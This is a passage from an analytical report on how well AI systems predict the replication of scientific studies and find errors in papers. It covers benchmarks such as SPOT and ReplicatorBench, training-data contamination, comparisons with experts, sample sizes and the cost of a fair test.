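That F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because seven of those 11 studies had replicated and predicting success every time would have scored 0.78. F1 doesn't count correctly predicted failures, which were the simulations' strength. When a simulated study found the effect, the human replication usually had too. But the simulations missed many effects that had replicated with people. In the most extreme case, a model detected only one of eight.

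Some of these misses came from how the models answer rather than from the study. At low temperatures, a model often gives nearly the same answer every time. If all the answers are identical, no effect can be calculated, and the team counted this as a predicted failure. If they are almost identical, the effect size becomes implausibly large because the calculation divides by the spread of the answers. The largest was 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.

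The test also wasn't blind, because Many Labs 2 had published its results in 2018, years before the developers trained these models. The experiment tried 15 combinations of model and temperature, with at most 13 usable studies in each, so the best combination would look fairly good by chance even if none of them worked. The approach is interesting, but this experiment is too small to show that it predicts replications.

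### Has any system beaten pooled experts on the same claims?

No AI system has clearly predicted replications better than experts in a blind competition. The median model in Round 2 of the Challenge had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.76 for SCORE's pooled human forecasts, but the human figure is based on 37 claims and the model figure on 130. The best models must have scored above the median, but nobody seems to have published their AUCs alongside human scores on the same claims.

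One sentence in the Center for Open Science's preprint on the first two rounds comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports that the best models matched or beat earlier attempts to forecast the same claims, depending on the comparison. Those attempts could include SCORE's machine systems, which were easy to beat, as well as its human forecasters. Picking the top models after seeing the results also overstates their accuracy, particularly when each team had three attempts.

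The experts may have done much better than the machines in Round 1. The New York Times reports that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. Round 1 also had 132 claims, on which the median machine accuracy was 51%. These may be the same claims, but the matching totals could be a coincidence.

After Round 3, the organisers promised a fuller analysis in autumn 2026, covering how far the competition had improved on SCORE's automated predictions, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers, so the organisers should be able to make a proper comparison with people by scoring the experts and the teams on every claim that both had forecast.

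Oddly, the strongest rival to the experts so far is a formula. Vu and Faridani predict replication from the original p-value in three steps:

1. They use the published results in a field to estimate how large its true effects are, allowing for the fact that journals prefer significant results.
2. For a given p-value, they work out how likely each possible true effect is to lie behind it.
3. They calculate how often a replication would detect each of those effects, and take the weighted average.

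Suppose a quarter of the studies in a field test real effects with 85% power, and the rest test effects of exactly zero. A result with a p-value of 0.05 would then have about a 35% chance of replicating in a study of the same size, because many results with that p-value would come from tests of zero effects. A result with a p-value of 0.001 would have about an 83% chance.

Vu and Faridani compared their forecasts with market prices for 70 studies from the 2015 psychology project, the 2016 economics project and the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. The table shows the Brier scores.

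| Field | Formula | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| *Nature* and *Science* experiments | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| Average of the three | 0.216 | 0.220 |

The formula did better in economics, the market did better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, and they tied in psychology. The overall difference of 0.004 is far too small to show that either is better. That figure gives the three fields equal weight, and it shrinks to about 0.002 if each study counts equally. Vu and Faridani made their comparison years after the outcomes were known, although they estimated the formula from the original studies alone.

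A tie with the markets is still remarkable, because the traders could read the papers and knew the fields, while the formula used only the test statistics and the replicators' rule for choosing a sample size. The formula was also better calibrated than the markets, which were too optimistic about replication. Vu and Faridani infer that the reported statistics already contain much of the useful information about replication.

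The Challenge's organisers gave the teams p-values for many of the claims, so a team could have beaten 0.25 with a p-value formula like this and no AI. In their announcements, they compared the teams with constant and random forecasts but not with such a formula. Until someone runs that comparison, nobody can tell whether the systems learned anything from the papers beyond the strength of the original evidence.

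### Tests of newer models

The Challenge's last round closed on 1 June 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since. No one seems to have published a blind test of how well the strongest late-2026 models predict replication outcomes. The existing results are therefore weak evidence for or against those models' ability to do so.

Some newer tests use replications for purposes other than forecasting. ReplicatorBench, which the Center for Open Science describes, has AI agents carry out replications and scores them on finding the right information, designing and running the analysis, and interpreting the result. This skill is useful, but it isn't forecasting, because the agent has already analysed the new data.

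A larger blind competition, the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, will ask teams to forecast the results of randomised trials from the plans researchers wrote before analysing their data. Its first round opens in December 2026, with a pilot prize pool of $500,000. One division allows any kind of model, so that the organisers can see how well unrestricted systems perform, and another is for reproducible methods. These are new trials rather than replications, so the teams will often have no original p-value to use. In a similar exercise with 22 hypotheses, human forecasters were right only half the time.

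## Can AI systems find errors that can be verified?

A system can forecast replications fairly well without finding anything wrong with a particular paper, for example by giving every interaction effect a low probability of replicating. Pointing out a specific mistake is a different skill and is easier to check. If a system reports that a proof fails at its second step, a mathematician can look at that step.

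Testers measure this skill with two numbers:

- recall = known errors that the system found ÷ all known errors;
- precision = reported errors that are real ÷ all reported errors.

Suppose a paper contains 10 errors. If a system reports 20 problems and 8 of them are real errors, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Reporting more problems tends to raise recall and lower precision, so it is hard to judge a system from either number alone.

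To measure recall, testers need papers with known errors. They can use papers whose authors have acknowledged errors, or insert errors themselves. To measure precision, someone has to check the errors the system reports, by repeating a calculation or asking an expert.

### Errors that authors have acknowledged

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contained 91 errors serious enough to need a correction or retraction, all of which the original authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025), found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and the open models found almost none.

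The results behind these averages varied widely by kind of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. Only four of the 91 errors involved statistical reporting and two involved experimental setup, so SPOT is a poor test of whether a model can find the faults that make a social science study unreliable.

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv after finding a specific error. Each model could list up to five critical problems per paper. o3 again did best, finding the acknowledged error in 48% of the papers. Most of the papers were in mathematics or physics, which probably suited o3 better than SPOT's duplicated images.

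That 48% also depends on the choice of judges. Two AI models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each report with the authors' explanation, and a match counted only if both accepted it. o3's score would have been 80% with Gemini as the only judge and 50% with o3 as the only judge. Gemini once accepted a report about an unnumbered equation as a match for an error in equation 13, on the grounds that the two were probably the same equation.

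Newer models do better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in mathematics or computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, found 16 (55%) in a single pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (90%). The tool divides a paper into parts, uses more computing time on the difficult ones, and has separate agents check each part with access to the whole paper. Another agent then merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented theorems or references.

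Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside SPOT's original 21%, but that comparison exaggerates the progress. The 21% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, and SPOT's grading was stricter. On the 48 SPOT errors that a reader could find from the text alone, o3 had already found 35%. The Google tool can also search the web, where it could find public withdrawal notices. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search for this reason.

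### Errors planted on purpose

Acknowledged errors are scarce, but testers can plant as many as they like. In an early experiment described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. This is the planted-error test closest in subject to the replication projects. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the errors in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. All the systems together found 93, because they often missed different errors.

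The seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and reported the best one, which is a common explanation for failed replications.

The scores on this test are more useful for comparing systems on the same errors than for estimating how many errors a system would find in real papers. Recall depends on how hard the errors are to find, and the person who plants them chooses that. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly reached the top of the scale, so he made the errors subtler. Nobody knows what mix of errors real papers contain, so GPT-5.5, which had a recall of 71% on this test, may find a larger or smaller share of the errors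 in an ordinary psychology paper.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. On a subset of 24 papers, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors when it read each paper in one go. It found 72% when it used OpenAIReview, a free program that checks one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. Six models using this program found 83% between them.

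With OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis, but only 47% of small changes to equations and numbers. Some of those changes may not have been real errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand and considered only 33 clearly valid.

The 85% is encouraging, since flawed design and analysis can make a finding unreliable. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one because it can contradict the unedited text around it. If authors misunderstood causation from the start, their whole paper may be consistent with the mistake.

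The number of errors a model finds can also depend on the prompt. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. When they requested a referee report with a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's recall to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. A low score may therefore be due to a poor prompt rather than the model's inability to find the errors.

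None of these benchmarks directly compares language models with statcheck or GRIM, the programs that check p-values and averages. The nearest equivalent is Zubeldia and colleagues' test on numerical errors, such as swapped digits and percentages that add up to more than 100. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of those in the astrophysics papers in a single pass. It found 91% when it could also write and run code. Given the same tools but only the one-sentence request, it never ran any code and found 42%.

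Statcheck applies the same steps to every result it can read, while an AI agent may leave some numbers unchecked. But an agent can read tables and unusual formats that statcheck misses. Researchers could compare the two directly by planting wrong p-values and impossible averages in both text and tables, then counting how many each method finds.

### Is an unlisted error a false alarm?

Precision is harder to measure than recall because a paper may contain real errors that nobody has noticed. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. If one comment matched each planted error, the other 441 could be false alarms or could identify real errors that predate Litvak's edits, so precision could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

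SPOT counts any error a model reports as false if it isn't on the benchmark's list. This seems to have been roughly fair to the models of early 2025. When experts checked what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported about a few of the papers, they found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit of measurement.

The same rule would greatly understate the precision of a better checker. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, with a second pass to remove false alarms. They then checked all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. If each of those 60 papers had come with one listed error and GPT-5 had found them all, its precision under SPOT's rule would have been only 60/316, or 19%.

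Bianchi and colleagues were checking their own system, and they knew what it had reported, which may have made them readier to agree with it. They considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. Even so, the results suggest that published papers contain many small errors. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and it found 60% of 90 errors planted in a separate test. If its precision and recall were the same across all 2,500 papers, the average number of mistakes per paper would be

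4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.4

Zubeldia and colleagues estimated how often each system raised false alarms by running it on papers without planted errors. AI judges and automated calculations then checked the errors it reported. For most systems, fewer than 10% of reports were clearly false, but this counts ambiguous reports as not false. Reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable, with 30% clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The team used part of its own reviewing system, Skepthical, to judge the mathematical reports, which may have favoured that system.

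A checker that finds nearly all planted errors can still be wrong about most of the errors it reports in real papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that found 67 of 68 planted faults in citations and cross-references, with no false alarms. But Claude Sonnet assessed 379 of the checker's reports on real papers and rated 14% as true and 60% as false. Most of the false reports came from failed attempts to look up references.

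Volunteers in the Black Spatula Project have checked papers on a larger scale, using language models to look for errors in published work and inviting experts to verify the results. The project is named after a paper on toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils, which gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that the project had analysed about 500 papers. According to ArnoldIT's *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025), which quotes *Nature*, the project is wrong about an error around 10% of the time. That would be impressive for models from early 2025, but the figure is second-hand and doesn't show how many errors the models missed. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents have since found faults in decades-old papers too.

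Authors can also say whether the reports were useful. Google offered an earlier version of its tool, based on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences. At one of them, the machine learning conference ICML, 733 authors answered a survey. About 65% said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and 35% said it had found a theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, but few would spend an hour fixing a problem that wasn't real.

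The table lists the main results. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

| Known errors | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 acknowledged errors in ten fields (SPOT) | o3 | 21% | 6% (unlisted errors count as false) |
| Acknowledged errors in 245 withdrawn papers | o3 | 48% | 30% (two AI judges) |
| 90 planted errors in AI papers | GPT-5 | 60% | 83% (human check of 316 reports on other papers) |
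| 29 acknowledged errors in mathematics and computer science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% alone, 90% in Google's tool | Not reported |
| Planted errors in 24 papers from eight fields | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | 72% | Not measured |
| 100 planted errors in psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 61% and 81% | 97% and 87% of reports not clearly false |

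GPT-5.5's recall can't be compared directly with that of human reviewers, because none of these benchmarks scored humans on the same errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in their first test paper, which is much lower than GPT-5.5's recall, but they reviewed different papers with different errors.

### Rerunning the analysis

Some errors are visible only in a study's data or code. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce published social science results, find coding errors and propose robustness checks. Some worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT do the work with minimal human oversight.

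The human-only teams reproduced 94% of the results, the AI-assisted teams 91%, and the AI-led teams 37%. AI assistance brought no measurable advantage, and the human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors. The AI-led teams also took longer.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about the tools the teams used. However, the experiment was run in 2024, so the version of ChatGPT it tested was much weaker than the models in most of the error-finding tests. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

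*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo et al., 2026) tested newer models on 180 studies from SCORE. Claude Opus 4.7 received a claim, the paper and a dataset, but not the authors' code, and wrote and ran its own analysis five times for each study. It produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. For the other 169, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, and its average effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect 24% of the time. GPT-5.5 did about as well on conclusions (81%) and better on effect sizes (34%).

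When the model's conclusion differed from the paper's, the model had not necessarily made an error. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the model analysed data from a replication, where the effect may really have been different.

Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies:

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
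| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

Holtdirk and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is more accurate. The human analysts were free to choose any defensible analysis, while the model's instructions may have kept it closer to the published analysis.

The scores also measure agreement with the original paper, so an analyst who corrected a mistaken conclusion would score worse than one who repeated it. Grading a judge by its agreement with experts has the same drawback.

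The model also seems to have made little use of the papers' methods. Given only the abstract, it came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 22% of studies, compared with 24% when given the full paper. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on the claim and the structure of the dataset. If so, it tested whether the data supported the claim, but not whether the authors had carried out their stated analysis correctly.

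### Carrying out a replication

An AI system that agrees with every paper would do badly on *ReplicatorBench*. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) chose 39 SCORE claims for the benchmark, of which 20 had met the replicators' criteria for success and 19 had not. An AI agent has to run its own analysis and then decide whether the claim met the criteria, so an agent that always answered yes would be right 51% of the time.

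GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached the same verdict as the human replicators on 30 of the 39 claims (77%). The older o3 matched them on 26, GPT-4o on 24, and the smaller GPT-5-mini on only 19. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy runs from about 62% to 87%.

Even 77% is disappointing, because the agents had the new data and, in the main test, the replication code. SCORE's human forecasters had neither, yet their median accuracy was about 70% on a different set of claims. GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for getting the code to run, but it did not always reach the right conclusion. One likely cause is that the agents had to translate code from other languages into Python, which sometimes changed the results. GPT-5 did worse when it had the data but had to write all the code itself.

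Finding new data was harder still. For 19 of the claims, the agents had to search the web for the sources that the human replicators had used. GPT-5 found at least one of those sources for 12 claims, but found every source for only three. An agent would get no credit for finding different but suitable data, so these figures may understate GPT-5's ability to replicate a study independently.

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) says the benchmark will continue to produce results for newer models. The center is also developing a test of whether agents make justified and consistent choices when they analyse the same data in different ways, and plans a later test for AI peer reviewers.

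## What can make a judge's score misleading?

SCORE's replication results have been public since April 2026, so an AI system trained after that may have seen the answers to any test that uses them. A judge can also get a misleadingly good score if it has more information than the experts or gets lucky on a small set of claims.

### Answers in the training data

The risk of contamination is even greater for older replication projects. Scientists and journalists have been writing about the most famous failed replications for over a decade, and a model trained on those articles can predict the failures without assessing the papers.

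A faint memory is enough to improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way towards the correct answer. If it covers a fraction w of the distance, the remaining error is 1 − w times its original size, and the squared error is (1 − w)² times its original size. The share of the Brier score that the leak removes is therefore

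1 − (1 − w)²

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the true outcome removes 75% of the score on that claim, and one that moves it 30% of the way removes 51%. Suppose a judge would score 0.22 without leaks, like the market on classic studies, but leaks move its forecasts halfway to the outcome on a fifth of the claims. If those claims are of average difficulty, its score improves by 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 0.03, to about 0.19. The judge would then appear to be as good as the early prediction markets.

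The formula doesn't account for memorized material that can make a model's forecast worse. For example, the model's training data may include hundreds of textbook pages praising a classic study but only one article reporting that the study failed to replicate.

Testers can check for contamination by asking the model to recall published results. Holtdirk and colleagues gave their model each paper's reference and claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged a study if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and found that contamination made little difference to their results. This check would work less well for replication outcomes, because a model can easily guess a yes-or-no answer correctly without remembering it. The model's forecast may also reflect something it read even if it can't state the outcome when asked.

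Another common check compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can wrongly indicate memorisation. They tested five leading models on questions whose answers emerged only after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because their general knowledge was more up to date for them. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out memorisation either, because if the older questions were harder, memorised answers could make up the difference.

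A better check uses as a control an older model whose training ended before SCORE published its results. Suppose a new model's Brier score is 0.06 better than the older model's on SCORE claims, but only 0.02 better on claims whose outcomes are still unpublished. If the new model's lead would be the same on both sets without contamination, then contamination accounts for the other 0.04. That assumption is doubtful if the two sets cover different subjects.

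### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can simply be instructed to forget everything after a certain date. The study used nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any of the models' cutoffs, and the other 276 after all of them. The team told the models to use only what was known before 2023.

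Despite the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have seen. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. If it had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets of questions, as human forecasters had (their Brier scores were 0.232 and 0.243).

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it used knowledge of later events. When Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, about 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention later events, but the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them. Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others.

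The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder for models to ignore. If so, the instruction would work least well for the most famous failed replications.

Other prompts may work better. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that two prompts based on recall consistently beat both a plain instruction and step-by-step reasoning. The improvement was largest when the forbidden knowledge was only indirectly related to the question. This matters for replications because a model might know that psychologists now doubt a whole line of research without knowing about a particular replication. But even a better prompt doesn't remove what the model knows, and *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) had earlier found both potential and limitations in the approach.

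Restricting a model's web search by date doesn't reliably keep out later knowledge either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "wuhan", limited to results from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The institute became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the ranking of old pages apparently reflected later knowledge. A search for an old psychology paper could likewise rank early criticism higher because the finding later failed to replicate.

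A model may know about events after its official training cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It might have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is still a safer limit on what it knows, provided that nobody updates the model afterwards and it can't search the web.

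### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

The surest way to prevent contamination is to collect the forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, did this by entering GPT-4 in a public forecasting tournament. On 23 yes-or-no questions, its Brier score was 0.20, worse than the median human forecast's 0.07. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same design would work for any newer model.

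In a replication project, the tester would choose a model version and a prompt, then register the forecasts with a date stamp before the replicators collect any data. Replicators who knew the forecasts might make choices that favoured one judge, perhaps without meaning to, so the tester can keep the forecasts secret by publishing only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the forecast file. Changing a single digit in the file would change the hash, so anyone can later check that the forecasts are the original ones.

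The Predicting Replicability Challenge gave slightly weaker protection against leaks. SCORE had already finished the replications for the first two rounds, so the results could have leaked before publication. The near-chance scores in Round 1 suggest that this did not happen in that round.

The details of a replication can also give away its result. Because the *Nature* and *Science* team collected more data only after an initial failure, anyone who knew a study's final sample size could tell whether it had failed at the first stage. Paleka and colleagues found similar clues in other forecasting tests. For example, a 2025 test might include an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the testers could know the answer in 2025 only if it was no. To avoid such clues, testers should give forecasters the replication plan but no information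 about how the replication went.

### Unequal information

An AI system may also beat experts because it has better information. Several of the earlier machine systems used a study's citation count. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, estimates that a failed replication reduces a paper's citations by about 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years. A recent citation count may therefore partly reflect the replication result. If the experts made their forecasts before the replication, the AI system should use citation counts from the same date.

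Published human forecasts can cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model might match human forecasters by copying them. A model that had seen SCORE's human forecasts could equal the experts without any judgement of its own. It might beat them by lowering every forecast slightly to correct for their optimism.

Sometimes the experts and the AI system receive different materials. In the Münster Center for Open Science's online game *Guess the Replication*, players predict whether findings replicate from a paper's title and abstract, and sometimes the journal's impact factor (its average citation rate). If an AI system outperformed these players using the full papers and statistics that the Challenge's teams had, the extra information might explain the difference. Laypeople predicted better once they knew how strong the original evidence was.

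Traders with more money can move a prediction market's prices further, which can skew its forecasts toward their views. In the Penn State markets that mixed people with trading programs, the programs received $500 and the people $25 per market, according to the PREreview critique. The mixed forecasts may therefore have reflected the programs' bets more than the researchers' opinions.

The remedy is to run the AI system twice. In one run, it gets exactly the same information as the experts, which tests its judgement. In the other, it can use anything available before the replication, which shows how useful it would be in practice.

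### Simple rules as competitors

A judge that has read the paper should beat a rule that uses only the original p-value and sample size. One such rule is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = a + b × z + c × ln(n)

Here q is the predicted chance of replication, n is the original sample size, and z is the number of standard errors between the result and zero, calculated from the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 gives a z of 1.96, and a p-value of 0.001 gives 3.29. The tester estimates a, b and c from older replications and fixes them before the test.

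The judge and the rule then forecast the same claims. For each claim, the tester subtracts the judge's squared error from the rule's, then averages the differences. Li and colleagues used this kind of paired comparison in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the study of prediction-market questions described earlier. To see how much of a difference could be luck, they used a bootstrap, which thousands of times draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. Four Claude models had an average squared error between 0.024 and 0.033 lower than the base-rate forecast's. Each had answered more than 1,000 questions, enough to make the lead clear in every case. A test with 130 claims could easily miss a lead of that size.

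The tester can also combine the judge's forecasts with the rule's. If the combination predicts new claims no better than the rule alone, the judge's forecasts probably contain no useful information beyond the strength of the original evidence. Adding the study's field and design to the rule would show whether the judge relied on them as shortcuts, as critics suspected earlier models did.

### How many claims are enough?

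A score from a few dozen claims is very imprecise. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUC of A, based on r claims that replicated and f that failed:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (r − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (f − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (r × f)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ estimates how often the judge would rate two randomly chosen replicated claims above the same failed one. Q₂ estimates how often it would rate one replicated claim above two failed ones.

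The table shows the results for a judge with a measured AUC of 0.76, assuming that every claim is independent.

| Size of test | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 14 studies, as in the test by Saynova and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 37 claims, as in the test of SCORE's human forecasts | 0.08 | 0.60 to 0.92 |
| 130 claims, as in Round 2 of the Challenge | 0.04 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| 274 claims, as in the whole of SCORE | 0.03 | 0.70 to 0.82 |

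The median AUC of SCORE's human forecasts was ten points higher than that of the Challenge's Round 2 teams, but the gap has a standard error of about nine points, so the experts' lead could easily be luck.

Comparing two judges on the same claims is more efficient. Suppose an AI system is right about 80% of claims and the experts about 73%, and that one is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the claims. The AI system must then be the one that is right on 13.5% of all claims, and the experts on 6.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

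(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.07²) / 0.07² ≈ 310 claims

If each judge forecast a different set of claims, each set would need about 570 claims. No existing project has even 310 suitable claims, but testers could pool several projects if contamination were not a problem.

Several claims from one paper also provide less information than the same number from different papers. They often share a sample, a method and a replication team, so if a judge is wrong about one, it is more likely to be wrong about the others. If a judge's results on five claims from one paper have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, those claims count for only

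5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent claims

SCORE tested several claims from some papers, so the last row of the table is too optimistic. A tester can either use one claim per paper or resample whole papers, rather than individual claims, in the bootstrap.

### When AI and experts disagree

If an AI system and the experts give the same verdict on a claim, they are both right or both wrong, so only the claims on which they disagree can show which is more accurate. In the example above, they would disagree on about 62 of the 310 claims. The AI system would be right on about 42 of those and the experts on about 20.

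But the AI system could win most of the disagreements just by being more pessimistic. A system that predicted failure for every doubtful claim would look impressive against forecasters as optimistic as the traders in the early markets. To check for this, the tester could lower all of the experts' probabilities by the same amount, so that the average matched the replication rate in earlier projects, and then count the disagreements again. If the AI system's lead disappeared, the system had probably only guessed the base rate better.

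The tester should also decide beforehand what counts as a disagreement. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides of 0.5 but are almost the same. A sensible rule might require forecasts to fall on opposite sides of 0.5 and differ by at least 0.2.

Replicating only the claims on which the AI system and the experts disagree could save a lot of money. If both forecast 310 claims and disagree on 62, testing those 62 is about as likely to detect the AI system's lead as testing all 310. But those 62 replications wouldn't show how accurate either judge is overall or how well calibrated its forecasts are. For that, the replicators would also need to test a random sample of the other claims.

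Replications of disputed claims need high statistical power. Experts and AI systems probably disagree most about borderline findings, and van Aert and colleagues found that one original study and one replication often can't settle whether a finding has replicated.

### A fair test and its cost

A fair test could work as follows:

1. The organisers draw recent papers at random and select one claim from each. They fix the sample size of each replication and the definition of success.
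2. They give the AI system and a panel of paid experts the same paper, the same statistics and the same replication plan, with no web search. The experts forecast individually, and the organisers pool their forecasts with a formula chosen in advance.
3. Each side names a single set of forecasts as its entry. The organisers register both sets, along with the forecasts from the p-value rule, before the replicators begin.
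4. The replicators test the claims without seeing any forecasts.
5. The organisers compare the AI system's Brier score with the scores of the experts and the rule, claim by claim. They then analyse the disagreements separately.

Limiting each team to one entry prevents it from trying several strategies and keeping the luckiest, but a contest that rewards only the top rank still encourages gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who picks the winner of an evenly balanced election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. The forecaster then has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of winning than with honest probabilities. A team in a replication contest could similarly gamble on an unusually low replication rate. Scoring the AI system against the experts and the rule, rather than against rival systems, removes much of this temptation.

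The experts could come from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which hosts forecasting surveys such as *The Impact of Journal Involvement on Availability of Replication Materials* and offers researchers access to its forecasters.

The replications would account for most of the cost. The Health Behavior project pays $750 for a replication that uses existing data. IFP reports that the cancer biology project spent an average of $52,574 per paper, and puts the full cost at roughly $75,000, including administration and donated supplies.

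| Cost per replication | All 310 claims | Only the 62 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (existing data) | $0.23 million | $0.05 million |
| $52,574 (cancer biology) | $16.3 million | $3.3 million |
| $75,000 (cancer biology, full cost) | $23.3 million | $4.7 million |

These are rough estimates. The $750 leaves out the organisers' work. The cancer figures often cover several experiments per paper, though a fair test would need only one. Most social science experiments on new participants would presumably cost something in between.

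Costs can also rise after a project begins. Grens reports in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the cancer team first expected to spend $25,000 to $35,000 per study. When the cost approached $40,000, the team cut its plans from 50 papers to 37.

Organisers also need to allow for unfinished replications. SCORE teams completed work on 83% of the papers they started, so a similar project would need to start about 375 to finish 310. The cancer project completed only 26% of its planned experiments, and at that rate a new project would need to plan about 1,200 to finish 310. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains some of the losses. The original authors were unhelpful or did not respond for about a third of the experiments. Two-thirds of the reviewed plans needed changes once laboratory work had started, and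 the team could make only 41% of those changes.

Unfinished replications reduce the sample, but they don't necessarily favour either judge, because both have already forecast every claim. The missing results would bias the comparison if, for example, the AI system were especially good at judging studies that are easy to repeat, which are more likely to be finished.

Adding sealed forecasts to replications that are already funded would be much cheaper. IFP suggests that the US National Institutes of Health could usefully spend about $675 million a year replicating some 9,000 influential papers. Even a small part of such a programme would produce enough outcomes for a fair test.

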